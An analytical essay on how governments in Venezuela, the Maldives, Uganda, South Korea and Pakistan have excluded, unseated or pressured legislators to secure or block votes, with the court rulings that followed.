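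Arresting Aranguren would not have been enough. Because the three-fifths majority was calculated from all members, the government would still have needed 99 votes in her absence and had only 98. Annulling her seat would not have helped either, since three fifths of the remaining 164 is 98.4, which rounds up to 99. The government would have had to annul two seats to lower the requirement to 98. Replacing her with a supporter gave it the 99th vote without anyone having to persuade or frighten her.

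Alternates normally protect voters, who keep a representative when a member falls ill or resigns. The system becomes dangerous when a majority can remove a member whose alternate supports that majority. The government lacked three fifths of the Assembly when it lifted Aranguren's immunity, and it used its smaller majority to reach that threshold.

Some of Maduro's critics thought the law hardly mattered. Caracas Chronicles' *I got 99 Problems, but an Habilitante ain't one* (2013) argued that it would not change what the government could do, and the opposition member Andrés Velásquez told a television channel that Maduro already had enough power. If they were right, the government went to considerable trouble to get powers it already had. The World Socialist Web Site suggested that the government wanted to look active against inflation and shortages before local elections on 8 December.

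### The Maldives: how 45 signatures became 41

The Maldivian parliament, the People's Majlis, had 85 members in 2017. President Abdulla Yameen lost control of it that July, when members of his Progressive Party joined the opposition in a motion to remove the speaker, Abdulla Maseeh Mohamed, whom they considered biased. According to Maldives Independent's *UN censures 'erosion of democratic norms' as arrest of lawmakers continue* (2017), the motion had 45 signatures, two more than needed for a majority of the house.

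The attorney general asked the Supreme Court to rule on members who change parties. On 13 July the court held that members elected on a party's ticket would lose their seats if they left the party, joined another or were expelled. Maldives Independent's *MPs will forfeit seat for leaving party, Supreme Court rules* (2017) reports that Chief Justice Abdulla Saeed said switching parties out of self-interest undermined multi-party democracy and threatened the country's sovereignty. He cited India's constitutional ban on defection and relied on Islamic legal principles because judges had to consider them where the constitution was silent.

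The opposition pointed out that the constitution already listed the grounds for disqualification, such as a prison sentence of more than a year or an unpaid court-ordered debt, and that changing parties was not among them. The court may have been right that defection was harmful, but India had banned it by amending its constitution, whereas the Maldivian judges added the ban themselves. They also exempted the members who had switched after the 2014 election and given Yameen's party its majority.

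The government said it was fighting corruption. Its parliamentary leaders claimed that defectors had taken bribes and deprived voters of the party they had chosen. On 18 July, police arrested Faris Maumoon, who led the ruling party's rebels, on charges of bribing members to support the motion. He denied the charges.

On 16 July the court clarified that its ruling was not retroactive. That should have protected the ten members who had already resigned from the Progressive Party, but the party had refused to accept their resignations. It later expelled them, which let it argue that they had left after the ruling took effect. On 18 July the Elections Commission declared four seats vacant, although the party had expelled three of the four members in March and April.

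Global Voices' *Crisis in Maldives parliament after rejection of no-confidence motion sparks lockdown* (2017) gives the minimum number of signatures as 42, and removing four members left the motion with 41. The deputy speaker treated the motion as invalid, although all four still held their seats when they signed.

Reports from the time show that four seats were declared vacant on 18 July 2017, and that the total rose to six by the end of the month and seven by October. It eventually reached twelve. Many later accounts instead say that all twelve members lost their seats in July.

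The opposition insisted on a vote on 24 July, when the motion's 14-day notice period ended. Soldiers padlocked the gates that morning. According to Maldives Independent's *Opposition MPs forced out after soldiers and police storm parliament* (2017), 41 members marched to the building, and all but four got past the police lines despite pepper spray. Soldiers and riot police then dragged them out of a meeting room.

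The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU, 2017), the global association of parliaments, recorded both sides' explanations. The authorities said no sitting was scheduled that day because of a foreign dignitary's visit and the independence celebrations. The opposition said the security forces had kept members out to prevent the vote. The police also had a legal reason to enter, because the military had asked them to remove members who had supposedly lost their seats.

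The ruling thus allowed the police to treat elected members as intruders. Over the following days they arrested three of the unseated members, and each warrant cited "a letter from the parliament" as evidence. The arresting officers did not have to decide whether the three still held their seats, because the Elections Commission and the parliamentary secretariat had already decided that.

When the Majlis met again in late August, soldiers kept the chamber shut until ten minutes before each sitting. On 23 August plainclothes soldiers stood between the speaker and protesting members while he held a vote on an ambassador's appointment, which 28 members approved. Maldives Independent's *Speaker conducts chaotic Majlis sitting under heavy military guard* (2017) quotes the majority leader, Ahmed Nihan, as saying that the opposition would otherwise seize the speaker's chair, as it had at the previous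 sitting. The authorities nevertheless told the IPU that there had been no military intervention or lockdown. By October prosecutors had 33 cases pending against 21 opposition members.

### Two readings of a quorum

On 1 February 2018 the Supreme Court unexpectedly cancelled its anti-defection ruling and restored the twelve members, which would have ended Yameen's majority. He declared a state of emergency on 5 February. *Advisory Opinion Issued to the Parliament by the Supreme Court Today* (Maldives President's Office, 2018) gives his reasons: the court's order had disrupted the executive, endangered national security and threatened the supremacy of the constitution. Within hours, police arrested two of the five judges, including Chief Justice Saeed. The remaining three told parliament to delay reinstating the twelve.

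The emergency needed parliament's approval, and the opposition boycotted the sitting of 20 February. All 38 votes cast were for approving the emergency and extending it by 30 days. Most reports put attendance at 38, though Raajje.mv, a Maldivian news site, counted 40 members in the chamber.

The dispute was about which of two articles of the constitution applied. Article 86 set the ordinary quorum at a quarter of the membership. Article 87(b) required more than half of the total membership to be present for a vote on "any matter requiring compliance by citizens".

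Critics, including a former attorney general, said that Article 87(b) applied. A state of emergency can restrict people's rights and gives the police more power over them, so citizens have to comply with it. On this view, the sitting needed 43 members and the vote was void. The prosecutor general took the same position and informed the police.

Yameen's supporters relied on section 38 of parliament's rules of procedure, which defined a matter requiring compliance. It listed six kinds of vote, including votes on taxes and on criminal or civil liability, and each entry referred to a bill. They argued that a resolution approving a presidential decree was not a bill, so the quorum was only 22. The resolution also stated that the extended emergency would apply only to people suspected of illegal activities and not to law-abiding residents.

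Parliament was unsure enough of its position to ask the Supreme Court for advice at the same sitting. The three judges first ordered the authorities to act on the extension while the question was pending. On 26 February they adopted the narrower reading and declared the vote valid. According to The Edition, a Maldivian newspaper, they said the general public did not have to observe the decree.

The narrower reading is weak because the constitution's wording is "any matter", which the rules of procedure limit to bills. A chamber that can define that phrase can get around the constitutional quorum, much as the Reichstag did in March 1933. Limiting the emergency to suspects does not help much either, because the police decide whom to suspect.

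A third way of counting was available. With twelve seats supposedly vacant, the Majlis had 73 sitting members:

| Rule | Members needed | With 38 present |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of 85 | 22 | Quorum |
| More than half of 85 | 43 | No quorum |
| More than half of 73 | 37 | Quorum |

In 1934, Austria's government had made an argument like the last one, that annulling the Social Democrats' seats had lowered the quorum. The Maldivian court never adopted this argument. In a later case, the court accepted that 39 members were too few to pass a law, which makes sense only if the total was still 85.

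### A missing quorum and the doctrine of necessity

That later case concerned a law against defection, which parliament passed in March 2018 with 36 votes. The law applied retroactively from 13 July 2017, the date of the court's original ruling. It was a bill, so even the narrower reading required 43 members.

The judges acknowledged that there had been no quorum but upheld the law under a "doctrine of necessity", according to Maldives Independent. It excuses a breach of the constitution when the state could not otherwise function. Government lawyers had argued that the opposition was using its boycott as a veto over economic and social legislation. Justice Abdulla Didi reasoned that members had a legal duty to attend, and that the opposition had admitted staying away on purpose.

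Göring had made much the same argument about a deputy's duty to attend. The argument has some merit, since a boycott can paralyse a parliament for months. But the Maldivian government had helped create the shortage of members. The constitution required by-elections within two months of a vacancy, and the authorities had held none. Filling the twelve seats might have provided the four extra members needed for a quorum, or given the opposition a majority.

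A quorum gives a minority little protection if a court can waive it during a boycott. The ruling party later passed other laws without 43 members present. On 1 August 2018 it amended parliament's standing orders with only 26 members in the chamber, while police turned ten of the unseated members away at the gates. The amendment moved up the next session so that parliament would sit during the presidential campaign.

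Yameen lost the September election to Ibrahim Mohamed Solih, the opposition's leader in parliament. Police had questioned Solih the year before for entering the parliament building. In October the Supreme Court reinstated the unseated members. According to Maldives Independent (2018), the judges held unanimously that the Elections Commission had misapplied the 2017 ruling, because the members had resigned before the ruling, which could not apply retroactively.

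The court had already taken this position on retroactivity on 16 July 2017, so it could have decided the case within days. Instead, the appeals lasted until after the election. An unlawful removal still achieves its purpose if the remedy comes after the vote, and in this case about 60,000 constituents also went without a representative for 15 months.

The idea of unseating defectors survived Yameen's defeat. In April 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a constitutional amendment that strips members of their seats if they resign or are dismissed from their party. According to MV+'s *Supreme Court Upholds Anti-Defection Constitutional Amendment* (2026), the chief justice noted that the court had upheld a similar law before. Justice Aisha Shujoon Mohamed, the only dissenter among seven judges, argued that voters elect individuals. The amendment has a sounder legal basis than the 2017 ruling, but it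 lets party leaders remove a rebel from parliament by expelling them from the party.

### Uganda: soldiers in the chamber

Uganda's constitution barred anyone over 75 from standing for president. Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, was 73 in 2017 and would have been too old for the next election. His party, the National Resistance Movement, backed a bill to remove the limit, arguing that voters should decide whether a candidate was too old.

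Opponents disrupted the debate in September, and the speaker, Rebecca Kadaga, suspended some of them. On 27 September soldiers and police entered the chamber, fought with members and dragged them out. Those arrested included Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer known as Bobi Wine. In October a senior police officer ordered district commanders to restrict the rallies where members were consulting constituents about the bill.

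The amendment needed two thirds of all members at both the second reading and the final vote. According to New Vision's *Uganda scraps presidential age limit*, that meant 290 votes. At the second reading on 20 December, 317 members voted for the bill, 97 voted against and two abstained. Most opposition members then left, and the final vote that night was 315 to 62, again with two abstentions.

Because the required majority was calculated from all members, neither the suspensions nor the walkout made the bill easier to pass. To defeat it at the second reading, opponents would have had to win over 28 of its 317 supporters.

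In *Male Mabirizi & Ors v Attorney General* (2018), Uganda's Constitutional Court upheld the removal of the age limit by four votes to one. It struck down the part of the same act that extended parliament's own term from five years to seven. Deputy Chief Justice Alfonse Owiny-Dollo said that members had put "narrow personal interests above the public good". He found that parliament had followed its procedure in removing the age limit.

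Nile Post's *Age Limit Ruling* shows that the judges disagreed about the violence. Remmy Kasule thought that several members had themselves to blame for the scuffle. Elizabeth Musoke held that the police could have restored order and that the army should not have been there. Cheborion Barishaki accepted that the speaker could have members removed, but she had not ordered anyone to detain them, and he called their treatment inhuman. Pulse Uganda's *Raiding parliament was inhumane but justifiable* reports that he still upheld the amendment because he found that the suspensions had not affected the result.

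Daily Monitor's *Judges order probe into police brutality, refund of age limit cash* quotes the court as leaving the injured members free to bring civil or criminal proceedings. The judges found that the police had no power to stop members from consulting voters, and wanted the officer responsible to account for the order. But they did not treat either kind of interference as a defect in the vote.

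Kenneth Kakuru, the lone dissenter, was as critical of the opposition as his colleagues were. He said that members had brought the intervention on themselves, though he agreed that an army was not needed to evict unarmed people. Yet he would have struck down the whole act, and The EastAfrican's *Uganda court delivers verdict on presidential age limit petition* (2018) reports his view that the speaker should have adjourned the house. He therefore treated blame for the disorder as separate from whether parliament could properly go on legislating.

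The Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in April 2019 by four votes to three. Chief Justice Bart Katureebe and three colleagues upheld the Constitutional Court's decision, so the violence did not void the amendment. Eldad Mwangusya, one of the dissenters, found irregularities from the start of the process. The speaker had to certify that parliament had followed the rules for amending the constitution. Mwangusya, as quoted by The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, objected in part that her certificate covered matters parliament had not discussed. He thought this made the whole process void.

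Lillian Tibatemwa-Ekirikubinza, another dissenter, saw nothing wrong with removing an age limit but still voted to annul the act, according to Nile Post's *Justice Tibatemwa*. If one more judge had joined the three dissenters, parliament could have passed the same amendment again by a proper procedure. The lawyer Male Mabirizi also took the case to the East African Court of Justice, which ruled that he had filed his challenge to the way parliament passed the act too late.

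The Daily Monitor's *A commentary on the Supreme Court judgment on age limit Bill* criticised the court's majority for upholding a law passed while some of its opponents were in hospital or detention. That describes the problem fairly, although most of the members who could have stopped the bill sat on the government side.

### What the judges asked

Courts in West Germany in 1957 and Uganda in 1966 relied largely on whether a new order had become established. The judges who ruled in 2018 and 2019 worked under constitutions that were still in force, so they could examine the votes directly.

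It is usually easiest to establish whether anyone broke the rules, because the evidence is in the official record. Mwangusya could point to a faulty certificate without deciding who started a fight. But the answer depends on who writes and interprets the rules. In February 2018 the Maldivian judges let parliament's standing orders define a term in the constitution. In the defection case they found a clear breach and excused it. Two of their colleagues were under arrest when they made the February ruling, which also casts doubt on how free they were to decide otherwise.

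Barishaki asked whether the breach had changed the result, as Justice Chandrachud had done in India in 1975. This test keeps a small irregularity from invalidating a law with overwhelming support. Ugandan law applies a similar test to presidential elections, which a court can annul only if a breach substantially affected the result.

This test works badly, however, when a bill needs a share of all members, because a court that only recounts the votes will always find that excluding opponents made no difference. Uganda's government could have locked out all 97 opponents and still passed the test. In Venezuela, the test would have shown that the exclusion changed the result, because the enabling law would have failed by one vote with Aranguren in her seat.

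A recount also assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way after a free debate. Members who saw soldiers drag colleagues away, or who could not hold meetings with their voters, might otherwise have voted differently. No one can know whether 28 of the 317 would have done so. Museveni's party had a large majority, and many of its members surely wanted the bill.

None of the majority rulings depended on whether the members who voted yes were free to vote no. Judges have good reason to avoid that question, since frightened members may deny their fear and others may falsely claim afterwards that they were afraid. Kakuru's approach is the closest to a workable substitute, because a court can establish whether armed men were in the chamber and whether the presiding officer continued anyway.

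If any violence voided a law, however, a minority could start a fight whenever it was about to lose. The distinctions that Musoke and Barishaki drew would reduce this risk. A court could accept that police had briefly removed disorderly members, but annul a vote if the army had entered the chamber or if removed members were still in detention during the vote.

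## South Korea in December 2024: troops sent against a vote to end martial law

When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, he needed the National Assembly not to vote, whereas most of the governments described so far needed a legislature to vote yes.

### One vote that could end martial law

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law without asking the National Assembly first. Under Article 77, the president must notify the Assembly without delay and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members, 151 of 300, demands it. This is a stop vote, meaning one needed to end a use of force that otherwise continues.

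A demand to end martial law needed votes from a majority of all members, whether present or not. The forces sent to the Assembly could therefore block it without winning anyone over, either by stopping the chamber from meeting or by keeping out enough members that fewer than 151 could vote in favour. Opposition parties held 192 seats and Yoon's People Power Party held 108, so the opposition could pass the demand alone if most of its members reached the chamber.

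Article 77 also allows the authorities to restrict the press, public meetings and the powers of the government and the courts under martial law, but not the powers of the Assembly. The Martial Law Act forbids the arrest of Assembly members unless the police catch them committing a crime. These rules did not guarantee that a president would obey a vote to end martial law. Syngman Rhee had ignored a similar vote for two months in 1952.

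### The night of 3 to 4 December

Yoon announced martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m. He accused the opposition of paralysing the government through impeachments and budget cuts, and spoke of "anti-state forces". About twenty minutes later, police began closing the gates of the Assembly compound. Some police commanders doubted they had legal grounds to exclude elected members, and from about 11:06 officers let in members and staff who showed identification.

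The army chief of staff, General Park An-su, became martial law commander and issued a decree that took effect at 11 p.m. Its first article banned all political activity, including that of the Assembly, local councils and parties, and set no end date. Choi Ki-chul's *All martial law commanders sentenced to prison* (2026), a report on the commanders' trial published by the Korean news site iNews24, says that Park asked the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, to block entry to the Assembly, and that the police shut out everyone, including members, once they had confirmed the decree. This second closure began at about 11:37 p.m. and continued until after the vote.

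The police left the National Assembly's gates partly open for half an hour, and many members came in during that time. Others climbed the perimeter fence, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, who was 67 and went over at about 11 p.m. Lee Jae-myung, the leader of the opposition Democratic Party, streamed his journey live, asked citizens to gather there, and filmed himself climbing in.

The first helicopters landed behind the main building at about 11:48 p.m., carrying soldiers of the 707th Special Mission Group, an elite counterterrorism unit. According to the Assembly's secretary general, helicopters made 24 flights by 1:18 a.m. and brought in about 230 soldiers, while about 50 more climbed the fence. Aides and staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at soldiers who tried to enter. At about 12:33 a.m., soldiers broke windows and climbed inside.

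Woo opened the sitting at about 12:48 a.m. Members shouted at him to hold the vote at once, but he waited until the motion was ready in the Assembly's system, because a procedural mistake might have given Yoon a reason to reject the result. At about 1:01 a.m. all 190 members present voted to demand an end to martial law, 39 more than the constitution required. Eighteen of them belonged to Yoon's party.

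A few minutes later soldiers cut the power to part of the basement, and soon afterwards the troops began to leave. Yoon did not announce that he would lift martial law until about 4:27 a.m., and his cabinet approved the decision at 4:30. Kim Tong-hyung (2026) writes in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, an Associated Press report, that members had broken through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police to force the cabinet to act.

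### The orders to remove and arrest members

Both the Constitutional Court, which tried Yoon's impeachment, and the criminal court that tried his commanders found that he had personally ordered generals to remove members from the chamber.

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun led the Army Special Warfare Command, which included the 707th. He testified that Yoon phoned him at about 12:30 a.m., said there did not yet seem to be enough members for a vote, and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. The Constitutional Court accepted this account. Other officers heard Kwak discuss the order because his microphone was on during a video link with his units.

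Some of the soldiers' commanders knew how many votes were needed to end martial law. Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, who led the 707th inside the compound, told reporters six days later that Kwak had passed on a warning that there must not be more than 150 members in the chamber. With 150 present, even a unanimous vote would have failed.

Yoon also phoned Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, which guards Seoul. According to Choi, the court found that Yoon ordered Lee to go into the chamber and carry the members out one at a time. Lee then told a subordinate to remove them. Lee's aide, who was with him in his car, testified that in a later call Yoon told Lee to get the doors open even if it meant shooting. The aide also said that after the vote Yoon told Lee to carry on, saying he could declare martial law a second or third time.

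The orders to arrest politicians went through the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's internal security agency, headed by Lieutenant General Yeo In-hyung. The Constitutional Court found that the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told Yeo to locate 14 people, including the speaker and party leaders, so that they could be arrested if necessary. Yoon phoned Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service, and told him to support Yeo's command. According to Hong, Yoon told him to round them all up. The criminal court examined a memo by Yeo that also listed 14 arrests, along with plans for running detention facilities.

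Cho, the police chief, told investigators that Yoon phoned him six times that night and ordered him to arrest members for violating the decree. If Cho's account is right, the decree's ban on Assembly activity could also make attending a sitting a crime for which the Martial Law Act allowed arrest.

### Why the orders failed

Waiting for flight clearance delayed the soldiers' helicopters by 42 minutes. At 10:49 p.m. the Special Warfare Command asked for permission to fly into the restricted airspace over central Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, operations chief of the Capital Defense Command, withheld approval because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. Clearance came at 11:31, after army headquarters intervened. Without the delay, the first soldiers might have landed at about 11:06, just as the police were starting to let members through the gates.

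Other officers received the order to remove members and did not carry it out. Lee passed it to Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, a security group commander in the Capital Defense Command. Cho told the Constitutional Court that he had asked Lee to reconsider and had told reinforcements heading to the Assembly to wait before the Seogang Bridge. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, a special forces battalion commander who was at the Assembly, testified that he had received an order to drag members out and had not passed it to his men.

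Kwak's role is harder to judge. Within days he said publicly that he had thought the order illegal and had not made his soldiers enforce it. But Choi reports that the court that tried him in 2026 found he had played the leading part in sending troops to stop the vote. Both accounts can be partly true, since he may have sent the soldiers willingly and then hesitated to have them seize members by force.

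Thousands of people had gathered outside, and some stood in front of military vehicles. Inside, soldiers blocked by barricades had to either wait or fight unarmed staff. Lee also told his troops not to carry weapons, and Park forbade the special forces to use tasers or blank rounds. The court counted these decisions in the generals' favour at sentencing, but it attributed the lack of direct violence by Lee's troops to reluctant field commanders and soldiers and to the citizens who resisted.

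The Constitutional Court had reached a similar view. According to Korea Law Daily, a South Korean legal newspaper, it held that the Assembly could vote quickly only because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their tasks passively. The plan's failure therefore did not make Yoon's breach of the law less serious.

Television and phone cameras showed most of this live. The broadcasts brought people to the Assembly, and any soldier who seized a member would have done so on camera. The cameras' effect is hard to separate from the crowd's, and the two court findings just described do not credit the cameras. But members of the government took broadcasting seriously. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Han Duck-soo, discussed cutting off electricity and water to some media outlets.

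No single refusal would have been enough to stop the plan. Even if the colonel had approved the flights at once, the soldiers would still have met barricades. If every officer had obeyed but arrived only at 12:30, they would have had half an hour to get through the doors and carry people out before the vote. The plan depended on many people acting quickly, and several of them had time to question their orders.

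### What Yoon disputes

Yoon accepts that he declared martial law and that soldiers and police went to the Assembly, but he disputes the prosecutors' account of what he wanted them to do there. The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026) summarises his position that the declaration was a warning to an opposition-controlled parliament. He told the Constitutional Court that the troops were there to keep order. If so, it is hard to see why he would have phoned a general about the number of members needed for a vote.

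Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun also disputed the wording of that call. Kim testified that the order was to bring out *yowon* (agents or personnel), not *uiwon* (Assembly members). By this account, Yoon wanted soldiers withdrawn because he was worried about crowding. Kwak answered that none of his soldiers was inside the main building when Yoon phoned, so Yoon could only have meant the members. The timing supports Kwak's account, because the soldiers broke the windows a few minutes after the call.

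*Yoon gets life at first trial for leading insurrection* (Han Soo-hyun, 2026) reports that Yoon, in a 79-minute final statement to the appeal court, denied that soldiers or police had used violence against members or citizens, or that he had ordered any. Insurrection in South Korean law requires a riot aimed at subverting the constitution, which includes using force to make it impossible for a constitutional body to function. In 1997, when the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of two former presidents for their part in an earlier coup, it said that this covers disabling such a body for a considerable period. Yoon's main legal argument was that a one-day blockade and the obstruction of one vote could not meet that standard.

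The argument is weaker because this vote was the Assembly's only means of ending martial law, and the decree banned the Assembly's activity indefinitely. If the soldiers had kept members out that night, nothing in the decree would have let them return the next morning. The blockade also lasted only one day because it failed, so its length is weak evidence that the organisers intended it to be that short.

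### Life imprisonment and a pending appeal

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* notes that the eight judges were unanimous on the merits. Criminal verdicts followed in 2026. On 19 February the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection. The Korea Times reports that the court held he had sent troops to the Assembly in an attempt to paralyse it and arrest leading politicians.

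The trial courts imposed these sentences during the year for leading the insurrection or playing a key role in it:

| Defendant | Position in December 2024 | Sentence at first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | 30 years |
| Noh Sang-won | Former military intelligence chief, alleged secret planner | 18 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of Defense Counterintelligence Command | 18 years |
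| Lee Jin-woo | Head of Capital Defense Command | 15 years |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of Defense Intelligence Command | 12 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae | Commander of the 707th | 12 years |
| Park An-su | Martial law commander | 10 years |
| Kim Bong-sik | Seoul police chief | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun | Head of Army Special Warfare Command | 9 years |
| Mok Hyun-tae | Head of the Assembly's police guard | 3 years |

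Moon's case mainly concerned the National Election Commission, where he sent soldiers to detain staff and seize servers. Kwak got the shortest sentence of the five senior commanders, although the court thought he played a large part in obstructing the vote. He had submitted a written statement early in the investigation and testified consistently, and the law that set up the special prosecution required a reduced sentence for such cooperation. The prospect of a reduction gave him a motive to say what prosecutors wanted, but within days of the event he had already described the order to remove legislators.

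Some of the officers who led troops at the Assembly were punished even though the operation failed. Seoul Shinmun's *Heavy sentences for former officers who joined the insurrection* (2026) reports that on 27 August the court sentenced former officers to between 5 and 12 years for their parts in the blockade and the arrest teams. It acquitted some others.

Prosecutors wanted the death penalty for Yoon. The February court said it chose life imprisonment because he did not seem to have planned very carefully, he had tried to limit physical force as far as possible, and there had been little actual violence. The second reason is difficult to reconcile with the later judgment against the commanders, because a president who tells a general to carry members out of the chamber is not limiting force. Other people were mostly responsible for keeping violence down.

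More evidence about the planning has also emerged since February. The court that sentenced the commanders in September found that Yeo had discussed specific plans with Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun several times before the declaration, and that Lee had written a memo the day before it about using a counterterrorism unit to seal off the Assembly. The court found too little evidence that Park had taken part in any preparation, which suggests that Yoon confined the planning to a small group.

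At the appeal hearing on 29 October, prosecutors argued that the trial court had defined the period of preparation and the aims of the insurrection too narrowly. Zhang Yun's *South Korean prosecutors again seek death penalty for former president Yoon* (2026), a report for Chinese state television, lists the sentences they requested: death again for Yoon, life imprisonment for Kim Yong-hyun, 20 years for Cho, and 12 years for Mok, four times Mok's original sentence. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027.

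Yoon is a defendant in nine cases, two of which have ended. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence. Kim Tong-hyung writes that Yoon had denied cabinet members their right to deliberate before the declaration, falsified and destroyed the official proclamation, and used his security service to resist arrest. In November his acquittal on a perjury charge became final.

In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of secretly sending drones over Pyongyang in about October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. A trial court sentenced him to 30 years, which the Seoul High Court reduced to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Kim Yong-hyun also got 23 years and Yeo got 10. If these convictions stand, it will be harder to describe the declaration as a hasty warning.

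### The prime minister and the party leader

On 19 November 2026, in the case of former prime minister Han, the Supreme Court ruled for the first time that the martial law of December 2024 was an insurrection under the criminal code, as Hong Yeon-woo's *How far have the courts come since that day?* (2026) notes. The court nevertheless overturned Han's 15-year sentence and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court.

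The judges found Han guilty of pressing ministers to sign the decree and discussing how to blockade the Assembly after the declaration, but not of suggesting a cabinet meeting and helping to summon ministers beforehand. Han Soo-hyun reports that the ruling rested on the principle that prosecutors must strictly prove that a defendant intended to subvert the constitution at the time of each act. The ruling weakens Yoon's claim that no insurrection took place, but it may help officials and officers who say they did not know what he intended. The Democratic Party responded by seeking to impeach the chief justice.

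A day earlier, a trial court had acquitted Choo Kyung-ho, the People Power Party's leader in the Assembly on the night of the vote. Ninety of the party's 108 members did not vote. Prosecutors accused Choo of keeping them away at Yoon's request, partly by changing the place of an emergency party meeting three times, and asked for a 20-year prison sentence. Choi Ki-chul's *Choo acquitted of obstructing the vote to lift martial law* (2026) sets out the court's reasons. Yoon had phoned Choo at 11:22 p.m. for about two minutes, but the judges concluded that Yoon had apologised for not telling him in advance and told him not to worry. After the call, Choo moved the meeting back to the Assembly and went there himself. The judges also thought he might have chosen the party's headquarters simply as a place for members stuck outside to gather, because police were controlling the Assembly's gates.

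Prosecutors had argued that Choo was guilty even without actively obstructing anyone, because he failed to do what was needed to end martial law. The court rejected this partly because the demand could pass without his party. The other parties did hold enough seats, but nobody knew at 11:22 how many opposition members would get past the police, and the closure that shut them all out began 15 minutes later. If it had begun an hour earlier, members of Yoon's party who were already inside might have decided the vote. The lack of proof that Yoon asked Choo for help, or that Choo agreed to give it, is a stronger basis for the acquittal.

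## Pressure on legislators who oversee armed forces, 2024 to 2026

Pressure on one or two legislators can decide a close vote without any soldiers in the chamber. In October 2024, Pakistan's Senate passed the 26th Amendment to the constitution with one vote to spare. Opposition leaders said that security men had abducted legislators and their relatives to get it through. The amendment dealt with judges, so the armed forces were involved mainly as an alleged source of the pressure. The 27th Amendment, passed a year later, reorganised the military command.

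### Pakistan's 26th Amendment

The amendment let a parliamentary committee choose the chief justice from the three most senior judges of the Supreme Court, and it moved constitutional cases to special benches. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif's coalition said that judges had exceeded their authority and that the amendment would restore parliament's. The main opposition party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), whose founder, Imran Khan, was in prison, saw it as an attempt to control the courts.

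Pakistan's constitution requires two thirds of the total membership of each house for an amendment. The margins were very small in 2024, and in the Senate there was none at all in 2025:

| Vote | Needed | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th Amendment, Senate, 20 October 2024 | 64 of 96 | 65 | 4 |
| 26th Amendment, National Assembly, 21 October 2024 | 224 of 336 | 225 | 12 |
| 27th Amendment, Senate, 10 November 2025 | 64 of 96 | 64 | 0 |
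| 27th Amendment, National Assembly, 12 November 2025 | 224 of 336 | 234 | 4 |

According to The News' *Voting on 26th Amendment*, the Senate had 85 sitting members in October 2024 because elections for 11 seats from the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa had not taken place. If the amendment had required two thirds of sitting members, the government would have easily won the necessary 57 votes. But the threshold was two thirds of all 96 seats, so the government needed 64 members to attend and vote yes, and keeping opponents away gained it nothing.

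Two of the 65 votes came from senators of the Balochistan National Party (BNP-M), a small regional party that opposed the amendment. Aaj English TV reported that the senators, Qasim Roonjho and Naseema Ehsan, arrived at parliament in white vehicles just as the session began. The amendment needed 64 votes, so it would still have passed if one of them had stayed away, but not if both had.

Their votes counted only because the Supreme Court had reversed a 2022 ruling on 3 October 2024, seventeen days before the Senate voted. The earlier ruling had required that votes cast against a party's instructions on a constitutional amendment be disregarded. A defector could still lose the seat afterwards, and the BNP-M's leader, Akhtar Mengal, promised to seek that penalty, but the amendment would already have passed.

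On 16 October, according to Aaj English TV, Mengal had written on X that Ehsan's son had been "abducted" and that she was confined to her apartment. He also said that nobody had been able to trace Roonjho since he went for a dialysis appointment. Ehsan spoke in the Senate the next day. Dawn's *Will file reference against defectors, says Mengal* (2024) describes her as too disturbed to say more than that the privacy of her home had been violated. The article also mentions reports that unidentified men had taken her husband and son, and a video of security officials bringing Roonjho to the house in a wheelchair. Mengal called the assembly "a circus where everybody is dancing to the whip".

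Two days after the vote, Roonjho resigned from the Senate and told reporters, with Mengal beside him, that he had been abducted and forced to vote for the amendment. He retracted the allegation shortly afterwards, and Geo News' *BNP-M senator retracts 'abduction' allegation shortly after resigning from seat* (2024) reports that he then accused Mengal of pressuring him to make it.

It is hard to know which statement to believe. Anyone who could force a senator to vote could presumably force him to retract, but a party leader can also put pressure on a member who has just broken ranks. The video shows only that officials escorted him, which they might do for any sick man. But Mengal had publicly reported him missing four days before the vote, before there was any defection to explain.

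The other allegations came mostly from PTI. Dawn's *26th Constitutional Amendment awaits presidential assent after sailing through NA* (2024) reports the party's claim that seven of its legislators had been "abducted" and that the government was passing the amendment at "gunpoint". Omar Ayub Khan, the opposition leader in the National Assembly, told the house that members had been tortured and harassed. Nukta, a Pakistani news site, reported that Senator Zarqa Taimur's son was abducted while she was abroad. Her party colleague Hammad Azhar said she blamed the security agencies. Nukta also reported that men ransacked a house in Lahore and took Ahsan Fatyana, the son of the PTI politician Riaz Fatyana, and that police registered a case against 25 unknown people.

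A police case confirms that someone made a formal complaint, but it does not identify the men or their motive. Taimur did not attend the vote, so if the men meant to make her support the amendment, they failed. But seizing relatives would have suited a rule that requires yes votes, since it leaves the legislator free to attend. In the model of voting under threat, expected harm to a son discourages a member from refusing just as expected harm to the member would.

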